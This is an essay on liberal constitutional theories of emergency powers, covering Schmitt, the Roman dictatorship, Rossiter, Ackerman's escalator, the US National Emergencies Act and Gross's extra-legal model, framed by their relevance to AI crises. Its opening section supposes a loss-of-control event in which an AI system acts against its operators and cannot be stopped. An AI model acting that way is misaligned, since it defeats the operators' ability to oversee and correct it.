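# Liberal constitutional theories of emergency powers and their bearing on AI crises

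## Who gets emergency power, and in what legal form

Emergency powers are powers that a government may use only in a crisis, such as ruling by decree, detaining people without charge, censoring the press, seizing property or sending soldiers into the streets. A state of emergency is the declared period in which the government holds these powers. Most of the world's constitutions provide for one. This is awkward for a liberal constitution, which divides power among several branches and protects individual rights against all of them. An emergency clause loosens those limits, and the official who gains power as a result is often the one who declares the emergency.

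Lawyers and political theorists have argued since ancient Rome over who should hold emergency power and in what legal form, mostly with invasion, revolt and, more recently, terrorism in mind. An AI crisis would raise the same question. Here the term means an acute event, caused or enabled by AI, that leads a government to seek powers beyond its normal ones. One example is a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Hardly any of the people who drafted today's emergency clauses were thinking of such events, so anyone designing or judging emergency powers for AI crises has to start from the general theories.

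### Schmitt's challenge

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, thought trying to regulate emergency power by law was a mistake. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." The exception, or state of exception, is a crisis in which the sovereign suspends the legal order itself.

Schmitt argues that a legal rule describes a type of situation in advance and attaches a consequence to it, which works as long as events stay close to what the drafters imagined. Drafters cannot describe a danger to the existence of the state beforehand, so, in the terms of *Political Theology*, "preformed law" cannot deal with "a case of extreme peril". Even if drafters write "in case of grave danger" into the text, someone has to judge whether the danger is grave and then decide what to do about it, including which laws to set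 aside. For Schmitt, whoever makes both decisions is sovereign, even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* notes, modern liberal constitutions acknowledge no bearer of sovereign authority.

The first half of this is hard to answer, since no list of triggers will ever be complete. The second half claims more than the first half supports. Someone must decide, but it does not follow that one person must decide alone, or that the person who declares the crisis must also be the one who acts on it, or that nobody may reverse the decision afterwards. The liberal replies to Schmitt nearly all work inside that gap. (Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, have more recently revived his side of the argument.)

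Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, Germany's constitution from 1919 to 1933, gave the claim its force. When public safety and order were in serious danger, it authorized the president to take whatever measures were necessary to restore them, with the army if need be, and to suspend seven listed articles on basic rights. But the president had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, at once, and withdraw any measure if it demanded so. The constitution called for a further statute to settle the details. Schmitt (1926) pointed out in *Dictatorship* that the Reichstag had still not passed that statute seven years later, and that until it did, the president's powers lacked the limits that emergency laws usually set. In the autumn of 1923, the national government used Article 48 to impose a military emergency in Saxony and Thuringia. The commander banned the Saxon parliament from meeting,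 and a government commissioner dismissed Saxon ministers.

In July 1930 the Reichstag used its right under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution to revoke a package of emergency decrees. President Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and reissued the decrees. In February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, he signed a decree suspending all seven of the rights that Article 48 allowed the president to suspend, and the Nazi government never restored them.

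The Weimar constitution let the president declare an emergency, choose the measures and dissolve the Reichstag, the only body that could stop him. Weimar supports the narrower conclusion that its drafters gave one office powers that other drafters could separate, as well as it supports Schmitt's thesis.

In the 1926 article, Schmitt distinguished a commissarial dictatorship, in which a constitutionally appointed dictator stays within the existing order however wide his powers, from a sovereign dictatorship, which abolishes that order to found a new one. He added that while a constitution is in effect, only a provisional dictatorship is conceivable. The liberal theorists want to know how to keep a commissarial dictatorship from becoming a sovereign one.

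### The Roman dictatorship

Liberal constitutional theories of emergency powers take their model from the Roman Republic. Two consuls, elected each year, normally held supreme command, and each could veto the other. In great danger this risked deadlock, so the Senate could call for a dictator. A consul then named one, by custom someone other than himself. The dictator served for six months at most and was not supposed to change the constitution. When he stepped down, the ordinary magistrates resumed full control.

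No other magistrate could veto a Roman dictator during his term, and citizens lost their usual right to appeal to the people against a magistrate's decision, as van den Berge explains in *Roman Dictatorship*. The sources record 88 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, twelve of them during Hannibal's invasion of Italy. The office then lapsed for 120 years, probably because Rome's wars had moved too far from the city to threaten it. The general Sulla revived the title in 82 BC to end a civil war and used its powers against his personal enemies, and Julius Caesar later held it for life.

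Admirers of the Roman dictatorship have to explain away Sulla and Caesar. Machiavelli blamed the men's ambition and the armies loyal to them, and denied that a ruler without a time limit was properly a dictator. He also argued that a republic is safer if it provides a lawful remedy for emergencies beforehand, because if it breaks its own law to save itself, later rulers will use the precedent for bad ends. Schmitt thought the law could not provide such a remedy for the gravest emergencies.

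### Rossiter's eleven criteria

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter turned the Roman model into a set of tests. *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) examined how Weimar Germany, France, Britain and the United States had governed themselves through war, economic depression and unrest. Rossiter concluded that no government can survive if it excludes "dictatorship when the life of the nation is at stake". The division of powers that obstructs arbitrary action in normal times also obstructs urgent action in a crisis. He used the term "constitutional dictatorship" for a temporary, legally granted concentration of power meant to save a constitution. He thought that democracies had used it successfully many times, but he also saw the danger that the dictatorship would remain and no longer be constitutional.

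Rossiter's eleven criteria are conditions a dictatorship must meet to count as constitutional. The Supreme Court of the Philippines listed them in order in *G.R. No. 171396* (2006), a case about a presidential proclamation of emergency. The table paraphrases them and adds a rough judgment of how far an outsider could verify each one.

| Task | Criterion | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
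| Starting | 1. The dictatorship is necessary, or even indispensable, to preserve the state and its constitutional order | No, it rests on judgment |
| Starting | 2. Those who will hold the power do not make the decision to create it | Yes |
| Starting | 3. The government makes specific provision for its end at the outset | Yes |
| Conducting | 4. Every use of power and every change in the organization of government follows constitutional or legal requirements | Largely, if courts stay open |
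| Conducting | 5. No right or regular procedure gives way further than the crisis demands | No, it rests on judgment |
| Conducting | 6. No measure is permanent in character or effect | Partly: an expiry date is visible, lasting effects are less so |
| Conducting | 7. Those in charge represent every part of the citizenry that wants to defend the constitutional order | Partly: membership is visible, but who ought to count is open to dispute |
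| Conducting | 8. Someone remains ultimately responsible for every action | Partly: the forum is visible, its willingness to act is not |
| Ending | 9. Those who hold the power do not make the decision to end it | Yes |
| Ending | 10. The dictatorship does not outlast the crisis | No, it rests on judgment |
| Ending | 11. The return to the earlier political and governmental conditions is as complete as possible | Partly, and only afterwards |

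The second, third and ninth criteria are the most useful because anyone can apply them by reading the statute and the official record. The first, fifth and tenth raise Schmitt's question again, because reasonable people will disagree about what a crisis requires and when it is over. Rossiter had no formula for settling such disagreements, but he held that the person with the power should not settle them. He wanted Congress to have the final say on whether an emergency existed and when it had ended, and he trusted its investigating committees to oversee what happened in between.

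Two other theorists of the period agreed. Frederick Watkins held that a dictator must never have the final authority to decide whether a dictatorship is needed, and Carl Friedrich held that the emergency executive should have no power to decide that an emergency exists. Friedrich also called for a strict time limit. The liberal tradition comes closest to agreement on the rule that whoever declares an emergency should not also exercise the emergency powers.

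The rule is necessary but not sufficient. In March 1933 the Reichstag, a separate body from the cabinet, passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws on its own. The act was due to expire in four years. On paper it met the second and third criteria. But when the vote took place, the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the building. Procedural criteria check whether the right body made the decision, but they work only if that body was free to refuse.

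The term "constitutional dictatorship" has also drawn criticism. An American study co-written by Cornelius Cotter, which the Philippine court quoted with approval, argued that the term always implies that constitutional processes have stopped. The study preferred to speak of government that is limited without being weak, in which the executive may have ample power as long as procedures for holding it responsible keep operating. Dropping the term would change little in Rossiter's list, but the preferred wording matters to a designer because it emphasizes criteria four and eight, the ones that apply throughout the emergency.

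### Presidents who declare the emergency and use the powers

Modern practice departs from the one rule on which these theorists agree. Sanford Levinson and Jack Balkin, in an article also titled *Constitutional Dictatorship*, contrast Rome with the United States. In Rome, one institution declared the emergency and another person exercised the power for a fixed time. In the United States, the president generally announces the crisis and asks Congress for new statutory powers. Congress grants them and usually fails to repeal them, so later presidents can use them in quite different circumstances. On this account, American presidents rarely need to claim a right to stand above the law, because Congress has given them discretion that in practice nobody reviews. Levinson and Balkin also describe "distributed dictatorships", in which specialist agencies hold unreviewable power, such as the Federal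 Reserve in the financial crisis and the Centers for Disease Control with its quarantine powers.

Rossiter anticipated some of this. Levinson (2020), in *"Constitutional Dictatorship" and the Iron Cage of the U.S. Constitution*, reads him as calling the American version particularly deficient, partly because so little restrains a president from declaring an emergency.

The United States is not unusual in letting its head of state declare an emergency. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt coded the emergency provisions of the world's constitutions. Of the countries with such provisions, 59 percent gave the head of state this power in 1950 and 81 percent did by 2017, largely because states that became independent in the 1950s and 1960s wrote it into their new constitutions. The share of emergency constitutions that require another actor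 to approve the declaration rose more slowly, from 44 to 56 percent. Only 15 percent forbid dissolving the legislature during an emergency, and Hindenburg used the lack of such a ban in 1930.

A constitution can let the president declare an emergency and still keep some of the Roman separation between declaring an emergency and exercising emergency powers. In February 2006, President Arroyo of the Philippines proclaimed a national emergency, citing a coup plot and a communist insurgency. The Supreme Court of the Philippines let the declaration stand, asking only whether it lacked any factual basis. But it held that declaring an emergency did not itself authorize the president to exercise emergency powers. She could not take over private utilities without a delegation from Congress, and she could not issue decrees with the force of law at all. Under this arrangement, a president can declare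 an emergency quickly and alone but gains little new power by doing so. The arrangement is weak if the legislature has delegated everything in advance, as Levinson and Balkin say the U.S. Congress tends to do. The ruling also came too late to stop police from arresting a protester without a warrant and searching a newspaper's offices at one in the morning.

A further doubt about the Roman model concerns what made it work. In *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship*, Nomi Claire Lazar (2009) calls the office "widely cited but ill understood" and rejects theorists' use of it as the standard case of a switch from the rule of law to the rule of one man. She argues that no state is ever purely under the rule of law, and that none is ever entirely subject to one will, as Schmitt implied it could be, even under the most extreme emergency powers. Formal powers, in her view, are only part of what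 moves or restrains a ruler. Van den Berge, drawing on the legal historian Marc de Wilde, similarly concludes that informal restraints controlled the Roman dictator more than legal ones did.

If that is right, a drafter who copies the six-month limit and the split appointment copies the less important part of the Roman system. Bjørnskov and Voigt's data give this worry some modern support. On their index of how much power emergency constitutions give the executive, which runs from 0 to 1, democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, so milder wording is apparently not what makes emergencies less dangerous in democracies.

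I would not push this as far as saying that the text is idle.

 

Constitutional text still constrains governments somewhat. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones, and political turmoil led to unlawful declarations more often than natural disasters did. Most declarations stayed within the written rules, which would be surprising if rules were irrelevant in a crisis. But this figure somewhat overstates how much the rules constrain governments, since a loosely worded clause is easy to obey.

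### Constitutional clause or ordinary statute

A designer has to choose both who holds emergency power and what kind of law confers it. *The Law of the Exception* (John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, 2004) distinguishes two models. In the neo-Roman model, the constitution itself gives emergency powers to an elected president. Article 16 of the French constitution is the standard current example, and Weimar's Article 48 also fits. In the legislative model, the legislature passes ordinary statutes that delegate special, temporary powers to the executive. It then monitors their use, investigates abuses, and extends or withdraws the powers as the emergency develops. British anti-terrorism law, with its independent reviewers, is an example.

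The label "neo-Roman" can mislead, because the modern version keeps the Roman dictatorship's concentration of power but drops much of its separation of roles. A Roman dictator took office for the task and left when it was done, whereas a modern president is already in office, often takes part in declaring the emergency, and stays on afterwards with a career to protect. In France, for example, President de Gaulle invoked Article 16 in April 1961 against a generals' revolt in Algiers and kept the powers until the end of September, although the revolt collapsed within days.

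Ferejohn and Pasquino regard both models as conservative in purpose. The powers exist to remove a threat and restore the previous legal order, and their holder may not use them to build a new one. In Schmitt's terms, both models permit a commissarial dictatorship but not a sovereign one. Under the legislative model, courts can review an emergency statute like any other, and the legislature remains involved throughout. But restoring the previous legal order is harder under this model than it looks, because statutes ordinarily change the law. Unless the legislature sets an expiry date and holds to it, an emergency statute becomes part of the permanent law, adding to the accumulation that Levinson and Balkin describe. A constitutional declaration at least makes it clear to everyone that normal government has stopped.

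Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that stable democracies had largely left their constitutional emergency clauses unused in recent decades and had turned to legislation. Those countries may have faced no threat grave enough to need the clauses, which would mean the clauses are untested, and Schmitt could reply that the real exception has yet to arrive. Or ordinary legislation may have been enough even for serious threats, because a government with a working majority can obtain a statute quickly and does itself less political damage that way than by suspending part of the constitution. The US Congress, for example, passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. The second explanation is more encouraging for liberal constitutionalism, but relying on legislation requires a legislature that can still meet and a crisis that allows it several weeks.

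Bjørnskov and Voigt's totals are compatible with Ferejohn and Pasquino's observation, which concerns stable democracies. About 90 percent of constitutions contain emergency provisions, but that figure includes provisions that have never been invoked. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014, but these include autocracies and young democracies. A declared emergency also need not rest on a constitutional clause. Countries without such clauses declare emergencies more often than countries that have them.

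The pandemic has since weakened that observation. At least 125 national governments declared a health emergency, including established democracies. Spain and Portugal invoked their constitutions in March 2020, while Britain and Germany relied on statutes. Many governments used executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency. A government in a hurry can avoid the safeguards in a demanding constitutional clause by never invoking it, so anyone designing such a clause has to consider what easier legal instruments are available.

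## When an emergency starts and how it is made to end: Ackerman's proposal

Under any legal form, emergency powers need an event that starts them and a rule that ends them. Rossiter wanted the end fixed at the outset but did not say how to enforce it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, worked out a detailed answer in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He expected large terrorist attacks to recur and feared that each would bring another round of permanent repressive laws. His scheme gives the government a great deal of power immediately, then makes that power steadily harder to keep.

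### Neither war nor crime

American law had two ways to classify the attacks, and President Bush called them war. Ackerman objects that few people belong to an enemy state's army, but anyone can be suspected of helping a terrorist network. A war between states also ends with a surrender or a treaty, and nobody will ever sign one to end a war on terrorism. A president with war powers against terrorism could therefore detain anyone indefinitely. The government was already holding Jose Padilla, an American citizen, in a military prison on this theory.

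Ackerman takes the criminal law more seriously. Prosecutors kept the Mafia within bounds, and no Cold War president held American communists as enemy combatants, even though a nuclear superpower backed them. But criminal law works when the public broadly trusts the government to keep order. A terrorist attack openly challenges the government's authority, whereas gangsters are usually content to leave elected officials in office. When an attack happens, the security services also lack the evidence that an ordinary arrest requires.

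Ackerman's third category is a limited state of emergency. Most emergency clauses rest on what he calls the existential rationale, a threat to the survival of the state or regime. On that reasoning, which shares Schmitt's premise, drafters should hesitate to limit the president at all. Ackerman argues that terrorism does not fit this rationale, because terrorists might kill hundreds of thousands of people but could not install a rival government. The surviving government would need to show a frightened public that it was back in control and was working to prevent a second strike, which he calls the reassurance rationale. The danger for a designer to guard against is then that a government that is going to survive anyway may end up "too strong in the long run".

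The main power Ackerman proposes is to detain suspects for 45 to 60 days on evidence too weak for an ordinary arrest. The law professor David Cole accused him of wanting this power to reassure a panicked public. In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman replied that Cole had ignored the aim of prevention. He reasoned that competent terrorists plan several strikes before carrying out the first, and that afterwards the security services have little to go on except their watch lists. A sweep will take in many innocent people and perhaps a few who are involved in the remaining plots.

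Ackerman compares the sweep to a quarantine. In his example, a virus escapes from a government laboratory. Each neighbor is probably not a carrier, but a single carrier could start an epidemic, and no test will work for sixty days. He argues that anyone who would accept a quarantine in that case cannot reject preventive detention on principle. The comparison holds only if sweeps catch plotters, and his evidence that they do is slight. He relies mainly on research on the Mafia, where arresting a few key people broke up large conspiracies. Cole cited the internment of Japanese Americans and the arrests after September 11 as evidence that sweeps fail.

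### The trigger

Ackerman would allow an emergency only after an actual attack. His draft clause requires an attack that "kills large numbers of innocent civilians" and threatens more such attacks. He rejects the looser test of a "clear and present danger" because security services always describe the threats they watch as serious, so a president could find a report to justify an emergency on almost any day. The report would be secret, and a court could not assess it before the situation changed. An attack is a public fact that politicians cannot invent. He also thinks the government can manage public fear by ordinary means before an attack, so the need to reassure the public does not yet justify an emergency.

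India's 1975 emergency shows the abuse Ackerman wanted to rule out. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared it after a court found her guilty of electoral wrongdoing, not in response to an attack.

The trigger narrows Schmitt's problem without removing it, because someone still has to decide what counts as a large number. Some of Ackerman's colleagues suggested a fixed figure, such as a thousand deaths. Ackerman preferred to leave the threshold to political judgment and rely on the legislature to rebuke a president who read the words too broadly. He thinks such verbal limits work only when another institution can enforce them, since a president can always find lawyers to argue that a case fits.

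### The supermajoritarian escalator

The executive may declare the emergency and act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, and for at most two weeks if it is not. This briefly departs from the rule that whoever declares an emergency should not also exercise the emergency powers. Ackerman rejected the Roman alternative of appointing someone else to exercise them, arguing that a country with a Churchill in office should not replace him when the danger is greatest.

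After that the emergency lapses unless the legislature votes to continue it, and each renewal needs a larger share of the votes. Ackerman calls this the supermajoritarian escalator. The table applies it to the US Congress, with every member voting and the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate left out.

| Period | Share needed | Senate: votes to continue | Senate: votes to block | House: votes to continue | House: votes to block |
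|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | – | – | – | – |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 51 | 50 | 218 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60% | 60 | 41 | 261 | 175 |
| Next two months | 70% | 70 | 31 | 305 | 131 |
| Each further two months | 80% | 80 | 21 | 348 | 88 |

Both chambers must agree to extend the emergency, so a blocking minority in either one can end it. The first vote requiring 80 percent falls between six and seven and a half months after the declaration. This fits Ackerman's prediction that most emergencies would end within six to eight months.

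Ackerman expects the later votes to change behavior from the start. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers mildly. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it in the first weeks, when opposing it would hurt them politically and change nothing, and then say a few months later that they have done their part. The escalator also lets an emergency continue if the crisis does. Poland's constitution allows ninety days and a single extension of sixty, after which the emergency ends even if the crisis continues. Ackerman thinks such a fixed limit tempts a government to break the law.

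A government might let an emergency lapse and declare a new one the next day. To prevent this, Ackerman would lower the threshold only as slowly as it rose. Declaring a new emergency would take 80 percent of the vote just after a lapse, 70 percent after two months, and so on. Declaring one in response to a real second attack soon after a lapse would also take 80 senators. Ackerman would presumably expect that many votes, since he imagines first votes of 99 to 1.

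The top step of the escalator also lets senators from a few small states end an emergency that everyone else wants to continue. The eleven smallest states have under 4 percent of the population but 22 senators, and 21 votes would be enough. Ackerman is willing to adjust the numbers, and says almost any escalator would be better than none.

### Information, compensation and courts

A president who needs opposition votes has a strong motive to hide abuses from the opposition. Ackerman therefore gives opposition parties a majority of seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and the governing party picks each chair from three opposition nominees. The committees see all documents immediately, decide what to publish, and report to their fellow legislators before each vote, in secret session if necessary. When the emergency ends, another body with an opposition chair and majority holds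 an inquest and publishes its findings within a year. The government may not censor political speech at any stage, because censorship would give the opposition a reason to end even a necessary emergency early so that it could speak freely again.

Ackerman would compensate every detainee who turns out to be innocent, with money from the security services' own budget. One reason is justice. In 1988 Congress paid $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American internee, which Ackerman calculates as $3.36 for each day of a two-year detention after allowing for decades of lost interest. The other reason is that an agency will try to find its mistakes sooner if it has to pay for them. He admits that Congress might refund the money, but no agency could count on a full refund.

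Ackerman does not want judges to second-guess the declaration of an emergency except in the most egregious cases, because he expects them to defer in a panic. The Supreme Court did so in *Korematsu* (1944), when it upheld the wartime measures against Japanese Americans, and such a ruling can remain as a precedent for the next crisis. At first, the judges' main role is to make sure detainees are treated decently. Prosecutors must quickly bring each detainee before a judge and state the grounds for detention on the record, though the detainee cannot yet contest them. Lawyers visit regularly, and the ban on torture is absolute. After 45 to 60 days the government must produce real evidence or release the person, and it may not arrest the same person again under the emergency powers.

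Judges matter most if a president loses a renewal vote and keeps using emergency powers anyway. The court then only has to check whether the vote reached the required majority. If the vote was 75 to 25 and the law required 80, the emergency is over, and detainees can immediately seek their release in court.

### The National Emergencies Act

The National Emergencies Act, the general emergency statute in the United States since 1976, works in almost the opposite way to Ackerman's proposal. The president declares an emergency alone. Each declaration expires after a year, but the president can renew it by publishing a notice and informing Congress. The emergency over Iran, for example, had lasted 22 years by 2001. The act also requires both chambers to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. By 2004 neither chamber had ever done so, yet the emergencies stayed in force.

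At first, simple majorities in both chambers could end an emergency without the president's consent. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, and Congress then switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If the president vetoes the resolution, 34 senators can keep the emergency in force, whereas 21 could end one at the top step of Ackerman's proposal.

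In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed, 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him, 248 to 181. Under Ackerman's rules, the emergency would have ended at its first vote, because only 41 senators voted to keep it.

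That outcome is typical. In *National Emergencies Act*, a guide from Congress's research service, Greene (2025) counted 16 resolutions to end an emergency. Congress acted on 13 of them to some degree, and one became law. President Biden signed that one in 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency.

The pattern continued in April 2025, when the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end an emergency that Trump had used to impose tariffs on Canada. The House passed its own resolution, *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* (2026), in February 2026. According to USQuery's *HJRES-72*, the vote was 219 to 211 and the resolution then went to a Senate committee. Both chambers had voted to end the same emergency, but the votes were ten months apart and far short of two-thirds.

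Reform bills would change what happens when Congress does nothing. The National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025, in the text on Congress.wiki, would end each emergency after a year without a renewal. The Article One Act (2026), still a draft in June 2026, would require Congress to enact a resolution each time the president wanted to renew an emergency. Ackerman thinks the automatic lapse matters most, because presidents will demand a vote if they need one to continue an emergency but are otherwise happy for Congress to forget about it. However, the draft has no escalator requiring larger majorities for successive renewals, so a president whose party controlled both chambers could keep renewing.

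### South Africa's section 37

South Africa's constitution already contains an escalator. Under section 37, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months. The first needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60 percent of the members. The drafters had lived through the long emergencies of the apartheid years.

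In an assembly of 400, the higher threshold is 240 votes, so 161 members can block a renewal. Ackerman saw that this was a weak safeguard when one party dominated. The African National Congress had won 266 seats in 1999 and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any opposition votes. After the 2024 election it held 159 seats, too few to renew one alone. The protection from a fixed 60 percent threshold therefore depends on the party system, which is why Ackerman wanted the threshold to rise further.

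The pandemic exposed a different weakness, which is that a government can bypass the escalator by using an ordinary statute. In March 2020 the South African government declared a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act instead of a state of emergency under section 37. A minister could extend the state of disaster a month at a time without a vote in the assembly, and it lasted just over two years. The government may have chosen the act simply because it suited an epidemic. Without a state of emergency, it also could not suspend constitutional rights and had to justify its restrictions in court under the ordinary rules. Even so, the country went through a lockdown and two years of special regulations without the escalator being used.

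Ackerman recognized this risk in the American case. In his reply to critics, he says Congress must also repeal or trim older statutes until together they give the president significantly less power than the new emergency law. Otherwise no president will use the new law. Cutting back the older statutes is probably harder than passing the escalator, because every agency will defend its own powers.

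### Tribe and Gudridge's objections

Ackerman knew that an amendment to the US Constitution was out of reach, so he proposed a framework statute, an ordinary law that would set the rules for later emergencies. The constitutional scholars Tribe and Gudridge attacked the plan on several grounds in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004).

Critics first object that Ackerman hardly says what powers an emergency would confer beyond detention. If the statute lists them in advance, the list may not fit the crisis. If it leaves them open, Congress will have to weigh liberty against security in the days after an attack, when it is least able to. Ackerman's reply partly answers this objection. He would include curfews, evacuations, border controls and limits on access to sensitive places, and he would always forbid deliberate government disinformation. He calls surveillance a hard case and leaves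 it unresolved. Congress would vote on all the powers as one package, so that members could not avoid responsibility by making a series of small decisions.

Tribe and Gudridge's deeper objection is to setting ordinary constitutional law aside at all. Judges need it even to apply Ackerman's own rules. He bans torture absolutely, for example, but a judge who has to decide whether sleep deprivation is torture will need the reasoning in earlier cases. Tribe and Gudridge also doubt that a statute can confine the effects of an attack to a fixed period, since even local police and public libraries tightened their rules after September 11. Ackerman answers that judges lower their standards in a crisis anyway, and that the lower standard is less likely to become a precedent for normal times if they apply it openly, under rules that cover only emergencies. *Korematsu* supports him here. But Tribe and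 Gudridge are right that emergency rules are not enough on their own, and Ackerman accepts in his reply that judges would use basic constitutional principles to fill the gaps.

The plan's legality is also doubtful. Holding people without an effective court remedy means suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, and the US Constitution allows this only in "Cases of Rebellion or Invasion". Tribe and Gudridge point out that Ackerman denies terrorism is war yet must call it an invasion. Ackerman cites President Grant, who suspended habeas corpus in parts of South Carolina in 1871 to suppress the Ku Klux Klan. Congress had defined rebellion broadly enough to cover an armed group that could defy the authorities without overthrowing them. The precedent is respectable, though Ackerman himself says these are not easy cases. He also admits that a later Congress could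 repeal the escalator by a simple majority, but hopes members would hesitate to destroy a safeguard publicly.

Tribe and Gudridge's best point, it seems to me, is about timing. If detention and surveillance can prevent attacks, the government needs them more on September 10 than on September 12. A narrow power that is always available, such as better sharing of intelligence, may help most, but Ackerman offers broad powers for a short time after the damage is done. His reply about second strikes justifies some powers after an attack, but it does not show how to prevent the first attack. This matters a great deal for a crisis whose first harm might be the worst, as some AI crises could be.

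### Separate tracks and the limits Ackerman concedes

Ackerman does not propose the escalator for every crisis. He criticizes constitutions that treat all emergencies alike and praises Canada's Emergencies Act, which distinguishes four kinds. Parliament must renew a public order emergency, a category that includes terrorism, every 30 days. The interval is 60 days for an international emergency, 90 for a natural disaster and 120 for a war. Disaster relief worries him less than counterterrorism because nobody regards flood victims as enemies, so officials are more likely to treat them fairly.

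Ackerman also acknowledges limits to his design. He allows that a grant of unlimited power may be plausible when there is a real threat to the state's survival, and he leaves open whether the escalator should apply in wartime. He thinks no legal structure will save civil liberties if attacks come too often, and he doubts that his own could withstand years of violence like the Palestinian uprising under way when he wrote. His design suits countries where attacks are rare enough for normal life to resume in between, but too frequent for courts to repair the damage at their usual pace.

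Separate tracks give a president who finds the terrorism track too strict a reason to call the crisis a war. Ackerman concedes that a president might ignore his proposed statute or claim war powers in addition to those it grants. The statute would make the Supreme Court the final judge of whether an attack amounts to a rebellion or an invasion, although he expects the justices to wait before they rule.

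## What happens if officials break the law or the law does not bind them

Ackerman's scheme works only if the president obeys it. In *Law in Times of Crisis* (2006), the law professors Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin expect officials facing a catastrophe to break the law sometimes, and ask how the public can hold them to account. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that law does much to restrain a president in a crisis, and rely on elections and public opinion to restrain the president instead.

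### Accommodation and business as usual

Gross and Ní Aoláin group most earlier theories as models of accommodation, in which the legal system adapts to an emergency but keeps its normal rules as far as it can. Examples of accommodation include emergency clauses, special statutes, and courts interpreting a right more narrowly than usual. Rossiter's dictatorship and Ackerman's escalator both count as accommodation.

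Accommodation depends on a clear line between emergencies and normal life, but Gross and Ní Aoláin think governments seldom keep to one. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974 and was due to lapse after six months. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until passing a permanent replacement in 2000. Officials and judges also get used to exceptional powers, so each new crisis starts with more of those powers already treated as normal.

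The main alternative is what Gross and Ní Aoláin call business as usual, the view that the ordinary constitution already gives a government all the power it needs and applies unchanged in an emergency. The classic statement is *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), decided after the Civil War had ended. The US Supreme Court ruled that the army could not try an Indiana civilian while the civil courts were open, and declared that the Constitution was law "equally in war and in peace". Tyler, in *Judicial Review in Times of Emergency*, finds that the government's position in *Milligan* has prevailed more often than not when American courts have reviewed wartime and emergency measures.

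Business as usual may make officials hesitate, but Gross and Ní Aoláin consider it unrealistic in a catastrophe. A government that believes thousands of lives depend on breaking a rule will probably break it. Judges who insist that the ordinary law still applies will then be tempted to stretch the rule until the government appears to have complied.

### The extra-legal measures model

Both approaches assume that every response to a crisis must fit within the constitution. Gross and Ní Aoláin drop that assumption in their extra-legal measures model, which Gross (2003) had already set out in *Chaos and Rules*.

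On Gross's account, an official who sees no lawful way to avert a catastrophe knowingly breaks the law, discloses what happened and gives reasons. The public then judges, directly or through its institutions. It can ratify the act: prosecutors may decline to bring charges, a jury may acquit, the legislature may pass an act of indemnity, or voters may re-elect the official. It can also refuse, in which case the official may face prison, damages, impeachment or defeat at the polls. Ratification excuses the official for that act but gives later officials no legal power to repeat it. Unlike Schmitt's sovereign, who suspends the law, Gross's official remains subject to it and has to ask for forgiveness.

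President Lincoln came close to this in 1861. While Congress was not sitting, he enlarged the army and navy without its authority. In July he told Congress that he had taken these steps, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify them, which it did in August. He argued, however, that his suspension of habeas corpus was constitutional.

The model is meant to keep emergency precedents out of ordinary law. In 1942 the US Army excluded about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast. A court convicted Fred Korematsu for staying at home in California, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that a military order lasts only as long as the emergency, but a ruling that approves the order creates a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any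 later government to use. The Supreme Court did not disown the ruling until 2018. Gross would rather judges refuse to approve an illegal act and leave the government to defend it before the public.

*Korematsu* also exposes a weakness in the model: a frightened majority is a poor judge of what its government has done to an unpopular minority. The public of 1944 would very likely have ratified the exclusion. In March 1942, Congress had made it a crime to defy the army's orders, with hardly any opposition, and it did not apologize until 1988. The model would have prevented a bad precedent, but it probably would not have kept anyone out of the camps.

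### Objections from Ackerman and Dyzenhaus

Ackerman worries that once officials have embraced lawlessness, nobody can say where it will stop. A president who openly breaks one law and wins applause may break a more important one next time. Gross answers that uncertainty restrains officials. They cannot know beforehand whether the public will thank or punish them, so they will take the risk only if the danger seems grave enough. Under accommodation they take no such risk, because the law authorizes their actions in advance.

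The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus objects to officials acting outside the law at all. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that legality requires officials to follow enacted rules and also to justify their decisions with reasons that someone independent can test, even in an emergency. Where ordinary courts cannot test those reasons, a legislature can create a body that can. Britain did this in 1997 for deportation cases involving secret intelligence, by setting up a commission in which security-cleared lawyers challenge the evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it.

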